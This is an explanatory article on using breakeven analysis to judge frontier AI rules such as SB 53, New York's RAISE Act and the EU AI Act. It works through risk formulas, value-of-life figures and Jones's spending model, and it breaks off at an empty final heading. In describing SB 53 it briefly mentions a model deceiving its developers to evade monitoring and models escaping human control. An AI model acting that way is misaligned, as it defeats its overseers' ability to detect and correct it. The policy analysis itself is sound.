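# Breakeven analysis of frontier AI regulation when the safety benefits cannot be measured

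## What is breakeven analysis, and which frontier AI rules would it be applied to?

Breakeven analysis is a method for judging a regulation when analysts can estimate its cost but cannot measure its benefits. They calculate the smallest benefit that would cover the cost and ask whether a benefit that large is plausible. The US Department of Homeland Security has used the method for counterterrorism rules, which present the same difficulty. It also appears to suit rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules exist largely to prevent disasters, and nobody knows how likely the disasters are or how much the rules reduce that likelihood.

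In September 2024, for example, the US Department of Commerce proposed that companies training the largest AI models, or owning the largest computing clusters, should report to it every quarter. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together, and that between zero and 15 companies were then above the reporting thresholds. It described the benefits without putting numbers on any of them. It said the reports would help the government judge whether AI models were reliable enough for military equipment, whether attackers could disable or steal them, and whether hostile states or groups might use them to develop weapons. Economists call benefits like these, which an analysis names but does not express in numbers or money, unquantified benefits.

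Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of this work costs $200. The reports then cost $1 million a year. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the rule breaks even by lowering the chance of that disaster in any one year by one in a thousand, say from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, a reduction of one in 100,000 is enough.

These numbers are small, but a report prevents harm only if an official reads it, notices a danger that the company missed or chose to accept, and has some power to act. The proposal let the department ask follow-up questions but did not let it halt a training run. The 5,000 hours also leave out the time officials would spend reading the answers. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether quarterly reports could plausibly bring about even a small reduction.

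### From cost-benefit analysis to breakeven analysis

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares everything society gains from a rule with everything it gives up, measured in money as far as possible. For a rule requiring better brakes on heavy trucks, police records show how many people die each year in truck crashes, and track tests show how much the new brakes shorten stopping distances. Engineers can use the test results to estimate how many crashes the brakes would prevent. The agency converts the deaths avoided into dollars using the value of a statistical life, the amount per death avoided that regulators use to value small reductions in many people's risk of death. It then adds the value of the injuries and property damage avoided and subtracts the price of the brakes to estimate the net benefit. The estimate may be wrong by a good deal, but each step is based on something that has been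 counted or tested.

Agencies sometimes cannot quantify a rule's benefits. In these cases *Circular A-4* (2003), the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies, recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, in which the agency asks how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. People who disagree completely about the danger can still agree on that figure, provided they accept the same estimates of the cost and of the harm. They will still disagree about whether the benefits exceed it, because that takes judgment about how the rule works. But this disagreement is narrower, since a skeptic only has to judge whether the rule is worth more than a certain amount, not exactly how much it is worth.

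How much breakeven analysis helps depends on the threshold, meaning the share of the risk a rule must remove to justify its cost. Few people who think the risk is real will object to the cost if the threshold is one part in ten thousand, and few will believe a rule can meet a threshold of nine tenths. Between those extremes, the analysis mostly helps people see what they are arguing about. A low threshold is also not evidence that a rule meets it, since a rule that does nothing falls short of any threshold above zero.

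### Why the benefits of AI rules resist measurement

Analysts had police records for the truck rule, but they have no comparable series of AI catastrophes from which to compute a yearly rate, and governments have barely begun counting lesser events. Under California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries of the safety incidents that developers report, but only from January 2027. Those summaries may eventually give analysts data on some near misses. But a year with no reported incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the law was working, that developers were not noticing or reporting what went wrong, or that a serious incident had been unlikely all along.

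The models also change faster than evidence about them can build up. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department noted that its reporting threshold, measured in computing power, exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it expected to revise the threshold as the technology advanced. California's SB 53 likewise directs a state agency to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year. A brake that passes its test one year will perform much the same the next, but an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, describes one model, and the developer may have replaced that model twice by the time anyone has studied the evaluation's effect on safety. Some of the relevant evidence also never leaves the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, pass on reporting that many employees of OpenAI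 and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, a belief that outsiders cannot check with public data.

When counts are missing, analysts often turn to expert opinion, but opinions on AI vary too widely to be of much use as a single input. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had people who were worried about AI debate skeptics on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100. After weeks of discussion, the typical estimate was still about 20 percent among the worried and about 0.1 percent among the skeptics. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth well over a hundred times as much on the worried group's estimate as on the skeptics'. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes,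 and both seem to be true of frontier AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the chance depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold a model back. If he is right, each of these probabilities already includes the expert's guess about how companies will behave and what the law will require of them. This is a further problem for an analyst who wants to estimate the risk without a rule, because the analyst has to remove that guess and the expert has seldom said what it was.

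Finally, successful prevention leaves nothing to measure. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and trains the model to refuse. If no attack follows, nobody can tell whether there would have been one without the training. Even when a safeguard clearly mattered, the law may deserve little of the credit, because the company might have added it anyway. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, but said their reporting was inconsistent and not always sufficient. More recently, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and no law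 required it to. Counting precautions like these as benefits of a new mandate would overstate what the mandate adds.

### The rules in question

A mandate here is a legal duty on AI developers, and mandates fall broadly into three kinds. Testing mandates require developers to evaluate their models, so that someone discovers a dangerous ability before a criminal does. Reporting mandates require them to tell the government or the public what they have built, what their tests showed and what has gone wrong, so that people outside the company can respond. Security mandates require them to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and can usually remove its safeguards. Most actual legal texts combine these duties, which makes it hard to tell which part of a law is worth its cost.

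The Commerce Department's proposal comes closest to a pure reporting mandate, since it would have made companies report on their safety testing and security without requiring either. It would have covered any US company or individual that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or acquired a computing cluster above a certain speed, and any that planned to within six months. They would have notified the department by email each quarter, then had 30 days to answer its questions about training plans, the protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, which is testing by people who try to make the model misbehave. The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final version.

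California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came next. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic capabilities, respond to what they find, use outside assessors and secure unreleased weights. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some incidents count even if they hurt no one. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring,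 outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives a breakeven calculation a rough size for the harm the legislature had in mind. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident through weapons, through crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or through the model's escape from control. The law sets no standard for adequate testing or security. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalize it for not following that framework. How much risk the law removes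 therefore depends a great deal on how demanding the frameworks are. The legislature also named public trust as a reason for transparency, which adds an unquantified benefit that has little to do with preventing catastrophe.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as similar to California's law in many respects, with additions on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. Both laws use the same compute threshold. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers agreed to replace the original test for covered companies, based on the cost of computing, with a $500 million revenue requirement. Developers have 72 hours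 to report a safety incident, and penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration opened in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit the same month. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These laws face some federal opposition. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that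 impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further than the American laws by requiring testing outright. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to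 meet these duties. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a recognized way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The most ambitious American proposal is still an outline. In the essay on pacing the frontier, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei set out principles for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or government-licensed outside organizations would test the models for dangers in biology,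 cybersecurity and loss of control. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release, subject to a defined administrative process. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company. The legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's outline also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check the results. Unlike a duty to test, report or secure, this rule's main drawback is delay, including delay to whatever good the later models would have done. The benefit is hard to measure even in days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from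 the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would delay it by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Their figures depend on one model of AI progress and don't show how much safety four months would add.

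No bill yet contains these ideas. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks without a new law since Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September. They also quote David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies can absorb its fixed costs. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

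## How is the required reduction in risk calculated?

The same calculation applies whether a mandate requires quarterly reports, safety tests or a waiting period, and it uses three quantities. The annual cost, C, is everything the mandate costs society in a year, including spending by developers and government and the benefits lost if it slows AI development. The loss, L, is the harm one catastrophe would do, in dollars. The baseline risk, p, is the annual probability of that catastrophe without the mandate.

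### The two thresholds

Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss over a very long run of years. A catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, although in nearly every year the actual loss is nothing. Now suppose a mandate lowers the probability from p to q. The expected loss falls from p × L to q × L, and the difference is what the mandate is worth in a year. The mandate pays for itself if the difference at least covers the cost:

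(p − q) × L ≥ C

Dividing both sides by L shows how far the yearly probability has to fall. This is the breakeven risk reduction:

p − q ≥ C / L

Dividing by p as well turns the drop into a fraction of the risk that was there to begin with. This is the breakeven share:

(p − q) / p ≥ C / (p × L)

If a mandate costs $100 million a year and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the breakeven risk reduction is $100 million divided by $1 trillion. That is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, a year. If the baseline risk is 0.1 percent a year, the mandate has to remove a tenth of it to break even.

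An analyst needs both the breakeven risk reduction and the breakeven share. The breakeven risk reduction has the advantage of not depending on p, but it does not show whether any mandate could achieve it, since a mandate cannot remove more risk than there is. A drop of 0.01 percentage points is a tenth of a baseline risk of 0.1 percent, all of a baseline risk of 0.01 percent, and twice a baseline risk of 0.005 percent. Only the breakeven share shows whether the required drop exceeds the baseline risk. If a catastrophe would cause a smaller loss of $1 billion, the same $100 million mandate has to lower its yearly probability by 10 percentage points. Even a fully effective mandate cannot pay for itself by preventing such events unless they would otherwise happen at least once a decade on average.

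LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applied this method to a proposal that US citizens returning by land from Canada or Mexico carry a passport or an equivalent card. They estimated the expected loss from terrorism with a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers, which combined experts' judgments of how likely various attacks were with physical models of the damage at several thousand targets. The estimate was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. The government's preferred version of the rule would cost about $360 million a year, so it had to remove between 7 and 13 percent of all terrorism risk in the country to break even. They also showed that a rule cannot be justified if it would have to remove more than 100 percent of the risk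 to break even, and that a rule that saves money overall doesn't need to reduce risk.

They then expressed the breakeven risk reduction as a frequency, dividing the cost of the rule by the loss from a single attack to get the number of attacks it would have to prevent each year. For a nuclear detonation they used an average loss of $42 billion, and found that the passport rule would have to prevent one detonation a century. With the model's worst case, $625 billion, it would have to prevent one every 1,400 years. In the AI example above, a drop of 0.01 percentage points in the annual risk is the same as preventing one $1 trillion catastrophe every 10,000 years. Many people find frequencies easier to think about, but they can make the required reduction seem smaller than it is. For example, a rule can't prevent one nuclear detonation a century if terrorists would otherwise set off only one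 every 500 years.

### Putting a dollar figure on the loss

L has to cover economic damage as well as deaths and injuries. The insurers' model counted damaged buildings, their contents and the business lost while police kept people out. It left out indirect losses, such as those from failures that spread from one part of the infrastructure to another, and LaTourrette and Willis knew of no reliable estimates of these losses. This omission could matter more for AI. A cyberattack that shut down a regional power grid might destroy little property but still do enormous damage by disrupting everything that depends on electricity. Leaving that damage out would make L too small and the threshold too strict.

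To put a dollar value on preventing deaths, US agencies use the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. This would prevent one death among them on average, and the $10 million they would pay in total is the value of a statistical life. Researchers estimate these payments from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, from spending on car safety and smoke detectors, and from surveys.

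Agencies' current figures are somewhat higher than $10 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central estimate for deaths in 2026 as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives a central figure of $14.2 million. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million after inflation. Using $10 million keeps the arithmetic simple and slightly favors opponents of a mandate. Using $14 million instead would make a loss consisting only of deaths 40 percent larger and would lower the breakeven share by a little under 30 percent, which is a small change compared with the disagreement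 about p.

Some recent changes have been much larger. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its past practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's way of valuing health risks, told Newsday that using a value of zero for the lives saved was "unprecedented". EPA made this change only for these two pollutants, but if an agency treated AI risks the same way, a pandemic that killed a million people would add only its economic damage to L.

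Injuries are harder to value than deaths. For an injury as severe as spinal cord damage, LaTourrette and Willis had estimates ranging from $79,000, based on wage studies that did not separate severe injuries from mild ones, to $4.9 million, based on how people rate life with a disability. The method they chose for valuing casualties could move the breakeven share for the passport rule from 17 percent to 7 percent. They also warned that adding medical costs and lost earnings to estimates of what people would pay to avoid harm counts some of the loss twice. An analyst who has valued a million deaths at $10 million each should therefore not add the dead workers' wages as economic damage.

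L also depends on whose lives the analyst counts. *Circular A-4* (2003) tells agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The White House budget office issued a new version in 2023 that gave agencies more room to count effects abroad, but rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. HHS's *Regulatory Analysis* includes a 2021 supplement on how to assess effects in other countries. The choice matters a great deal for AI because an engineered virus would spread across borders. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so valuing every life at $10 million would make the loss from human extinction about 24 times as large as the American part alone. However, economists commonly use lower values for poorer countries, where people have less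 money to spend on safety.

Agencies have disagreed even about the value of lives within the country. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled the value for children. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing, among other reasons, the appearance of "improperly inflating benefits" to support rules it wanted (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026). An analyst who chose an unusually high value to justify an AI mandate could expect the same accusation.

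### Four sizes of catastrophe

Nobody knows how large an AI catastrophe would be, so the calculation should cover several sizes. The smallest useful size comes from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's copy of the law, which sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in property damage. At $10 million per death, 50 deaths come to $500 million, and 50 serious injuries would usually come to less. Using $1 billion as the law's minimum therefore slightly favors a mandate, because a larger loss lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify it. The table shows how much a mandate costing $100 million a year would have to lower the yearly probability of each catastrophe to break even.

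| Catastrophe | L | Breakeven risk reduction, per year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's floor | $1 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Very large economic damage, or 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| The death of everyone in the United States (about 340 million people) | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 34 million |

The required reduction shrinks quickly down the table, but the baseline risk probably shrinks too, since larger disasters tend to be rarer. If a catastrophe ten times as large is one-tenth as likely, the expected loss and the breakeven share stay the same. A larger L therefore makes a mandate easier to justify only if the probability does not fall as fast as the loss rises.

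### Can the value of a statistical life be used for extinction?

The $3.4 quadrillion figure comes from multiplying a country's population by a value that economists measured on small risks. There are good reasons to doubt this step. EPA explains that its rules typically change a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and that the value does not represent what anyone would pay to prevent a death that is certain to happen. The total is also far more than anyone could pay. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of annual US economic output at about $310 billion, so $3.4 quadrillion is roughly 110 years of US output.

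However, the breakeven calculation multiplies the $3.4 quadrillion by a change in probability, which can be small. Suppose a mandate lowers the yearly chance that everyone in the country dies from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent. Each person's risk falls by 1 in 10,000, which is well within the range that EPA describes. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each person, or $340 billion to all 340 million people. Multiplying $3.4 quadrillion by 0.01 percentage points gives the same $340 billion. So for small reductions, the $3.4 quadrillion is only a shorthand for adding up what many people would pay for a little more safety.

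The shorthand becomes less reliable as the reduction grows. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has estimated how much the United States should spend on AI risk, points out in Gilson's article that valuing a life at $10 million implies paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of one death. That is more than the country's annual output per person, which is about $86,000. Many people could not pay that much, so they would probably give up less than ten times as much for a reduction of 1 percent as for a reduction of 0.1 percent.

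The figure may also be too low, because the people in the wage studies were paying only for their own safety. If they died, their children would still inherit their savings, and their country and their work would survive. Extinction would destroy all of that too, and no wage study measures what people would pay to protect it. LaTourrette and Willis made a milder version of this point about terrorism. People find risks less acceptable when they cannot control them, understand them poorly, or might see thousands die at once, so values taken from workplace and car accidents may be too small for terrorist attacks.

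I don't expect economists to agree on a correction, because the limits on what people can pay push the figure down and the loss of everything they care about pushes it up. The practical answer is to show the result for a million deaths alongside any extinction figure. The required reduction for a million deaths is 340 times as large, so if the mandate still looks worthwhile, the dispute about extinction does not affect the conclusion.

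### Discounting and future generations

The $3.4 quadrillion covers only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a further loss. Some say it is not, because an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Others think the absence of billions of good lives would be the worst thing about extinction. The value of a statistical life cannot settle this question, because it measures what living people pay for their own safety.

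If an analyst counts future people, how much they add depends almost entirely on discounting, the practice of giving costs and benefits less weight the later they come. *Circular A-4* (2003) tells agencies to use yearly discount rates of 3 percent and 7 percent. A benefit of $1 in a hundred years is worth about 5 cents today at 3 percent and about a tenth of a cent at 7 percent.

We can use HHS's figures to estimate how this changes L. According to Kearsley, an average 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years, equivalent to 23.1 years after discounting at 3 percent. If each person who dies is always replaced by another, the years lived continue forever, and their discounted total at 3 percent is 33.3. Counting all future generations therefore raises the loss by only about 44 percent, if every year of life has the same value. At 7 percent, it raises the loss by about 4 percent.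 At 1 percent, the loss roughly triples, and with no discounting it is limited only by how long humanity would otherwise have survived.

At the usual discount rates, a person who believes that future generations matter can therefore get almost the same breakeven share as someone who ignores them. The real disagreement is about the rate. One argument for discounting is that money invested today can grow and do more good later. That is a sensible reason to prefer a dollar now to a dollar in 2126, but it is much less clear that it is a reason to care less about a death in 2126. Under the 2003 circular, agencies may test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. The version rescinded in 2025 used a rate of 2 percent that gradually fell to 1.1 percent for the distant future.

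### One-off costs, later dangers and several catastrophes at once

Discounting also helps with costs that do not recur every year. A security mandate, for example, might require a developer to rebuild its data centers once and then spend comparatively little on running them. To include the rebuilding in C, the analyst converts the one-off cost, K, into equal yearly payments over the number of years, T, that the investment stays useful. With a discount rate of r, the yearly payment is:

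K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

If the rebuilding costs $1 billion and lasts ten years, this comes to $117 million a year at 3 percent and $142 million at 7 percent. LaTourrette and Willis also spread costs over ten years, and the choice of rate made little difference to the passport rule, which cost $360 million a year at 3 percent and $380 million at 7 percent. For AI, it is harder to predict how long the investment will last than to choose a rate. If new chips or new kinds of attack make the rebuilt data centers obsolete after three years, the same $1 billion costs $354 million a year at 3 percent, about three times as much as over ten years.

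When the risk and the cost are the same every year, discounting does not affect the threshold, because it reduces the benefits and the costs in the same proportion. It raises the threshold when the danger comes later than the costs. Suppose a mandate costs $100 million a year for ten years, but AI models will only become capable of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe after the first five. Five years of benefits then have to cover ten years of costs. Without discounting, the mandate would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points in each of the last five years, instead of by 0.01 in each of the ten. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the required reduction is about 0.022 points, and at 7 percent it is about 0.024. Discounting therefore modestly raises the reduction required to justify acting early, and an analyst can weigh that increase against the chance that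 the danger arrives sooner than expected.

A single mandate may also reduce the risk of several kinds of catastrophe. It then breaks even when the reductions in expected loss add up to C. In an invented example, large cyberattacks have an expected loss of $200 million a year, attacks with engineered viruses $500 million, and AI systems escaping human control $300 million. A mandate that costs $100 million a year has to remove a tenth of the $1 billion total to break even. If it affects only cyberattacks, it has to remove half of their expected loss.

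Testing the catastrophes separately can give the wrong answer. A mandate that removes a tenth of each risk exactly breaks even, but it would fail all three tests because each would compare the full $100 million cost with the benefit from only one catastrophe. Separate thresholds can show which single catastrophe would be enough to justify a rule, but not whether the rule is worthwhile overall. The US Transportation Security Administration has calculated separate thresholds for four attack scenarios, according to a review by the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. The reviewers gave the agency four points out of five for its handling of uncertainty and none for empirical evidence that the rule would work.

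Adding up the risks also helps the analyst notice when a mandate moves danger from one place to another. LaTourrette and Willis pointed out that terrorists may respond to better security at one target by attacking another. Similarly, thieves who can no longer steal model weights from an American developer might go after a company with weaker defenses. That theft would become more likely, and the analyst has to subtract the extra expected loss from the mandate's benefits.

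Finally, a mandate may have benefits that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Testing might uncover ordinary faults that would have cost customers money. If analysts can measure these side benefits, B, they can subtract them from the cost before calculating the threshold. With all the catastrophes included, the breakeven share becomes:

(C − B) / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …)

If the $100 million mandate prevents $30 million a year in ordinary faults, it only needs to remove 7 percent of a $1 billion expected loss instead of 10 percent. If B is larger than C, the mandate needs no safety benefit to break even. Only measured benefits belong in B, since a guess would bring back the problem that breakeven analysis is meant to avoid. LaTourrette and Willis noted that the passport rule might also reduce smuggling, and that leaving this out made their threshold too high. They also noted that the rule might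 reduce trade with Canada and Mexico, a cost whose omission made the threshold too low.

### Showing the result as a curve

A single breakeven share is of little use to a reader who rejects the estimate of the baseline risk, p, behind it. A graph is better, with p on the horizontal axis and the share of the risk removed, from zero to 100 percent, on the vertical axis. For a given cost and loss, the points where the mandate breaks even form a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. The mandate is worth its cost at any point above the curve. Readers can find their own estimate of p on the horizontal axis, read the breakeven share off the curve, and judge whether the mandate could plausibly remove that much of the risk.

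The table gives points on four such curves, one for each size of catastrophe, again for a mandate costing $100 million a year. "Impossible" means the mandate would have to remove more than 100% of the risk to break even.

| Baseline risk, per year | $1 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $3.4 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | impossible | impossible | 100% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | impossible | 100% | 10% | 0.03% |
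| 0.1% | impossible | 10% | 1% | 0.003% |
| 1% | impossible | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00003% |

The risks and shares cover such a wide range that the graph is easier to read with logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. This turns the curves into parallel straight lines. Doubling the cost moves a line up by the same distance everywhere, and an analyst who is unsure of the cost can draw a band instead of a line. For the passport rule, costs between $270 million and $520 million gave a band in which the highest threshold was about twice the lowest. Varying the risk of terrorism from half to double its baseline had a larger effect, changing the threshold by a factor of four. When the way of valuing casualties was also varied, the breakeven share ranged from 3.5 percent to 35 percent.

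Readers who are more confident about what a mandate would achieve than about the size of the danger can use the same graph. They can start on the side, at the share of the risk they think the mandate would remove, and read across to find how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the mandate to break even. That probability is C divided by the share times L. If they think a $100 million mandate would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it is worth having whenever the baseline risk is above 0.1 percent a year. An article in Slate applied this approach to US homeland security spending, calculating how many attacks would have to occur to justify the money.

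Two readers of the graph can start from very different estimates of the risk. The estimates of existential risk that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected were typically about 20 percent among the worried and 0.1 percent among the skeptics. Spread evenly over the remaining years of the century, these come to roughly 0.3 percent and 0.0013 percent a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone in the United States, a $100 million mandate would have to remove about 0.001 percent of the risk to break even on the worried estimate, and about 0.2 percent on the skeptical one. If the same yearly probabilities applied to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the mandate would have to remove about 3 percent of the risk on the worried estimate, while on the skeptical one even removing all of the risk would not cover the mandate's cost.

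## What have published calculations for AI risk found?

The best-known calculations for AI catastrophes estimate how much a government should spend on preventing them. No one seems to have published a breakeven calculation for any particular AI mandate, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The spending studies are still useful because they have to put numbers on the loss and the baseline risk. They also have to assume how much safety a dollar buys, and their conclusions depend heavily on that assumption.

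### What Americans gave up during Covid

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts by comparing AI to the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 carried a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent, and Americans responded by limiting their activity, which reduced U.S. GDP by nearly 4 percent. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice might make sense for AI.

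Jones draws only limited conclusions from the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. Also, the 0.3 percent counts people who died in spite of the precautions, so the comparison doesn't show how much safety people got for what they gave up. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones had estimated that avoiding the pandemic entirely would have been worth 28 percent of a year's GDP, assuming that Covid would kill 0.44 percent of people.

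Jones's second argument values a life at $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That payment protects perhaps 40 more years of life, so it makes sense to spread it out. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person, and over ten years to about 12 percent. These are upper limits because they assume the spending removes the whole risk, and a program that removes a tenth of the risk is worth only a tenth as much.

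### How Jones models the effect of spending

Jones moves from an upper limit to a recommended amount by modeling an average person who divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. With no spending on safety, the chance that it kills everyone is 1 percent. This is a cautious assumption, since the median estimate of existential risk in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

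Two numbers describe how well the spending works. The first, φ, is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and Jones sets it at one half. The second, ξ, is the fraction of that removable part that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on it. He sets this at one half too. Each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before. If δ₀ is the risk without spending and m is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

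δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^m]

Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years, for example, adds up to a tenth of a year's GDP, so m is 0.1. The risk falls from 1 percent to about 0.967 percent. Jones tries a wide range of values for φ and ξ rather than estimating them from data.

With the baseline values, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best amount is 8.3 percent if the initial risk is only half as large, 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, and 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Counting the welfare of one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the best amount to 29.5 percent.

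Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, and the average was 8.1 percent. The best amount was zero in 33 percent of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13 percent.

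He also derives a rule for when to spend nothing. Let W be the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, and let T be the number of years of spending. The best amount is zero if:

ξ × T × W < 1

In the baseline case, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls below 1 if the removable share is five times smaller, if spending is five times less effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

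### A breakeven check on the model

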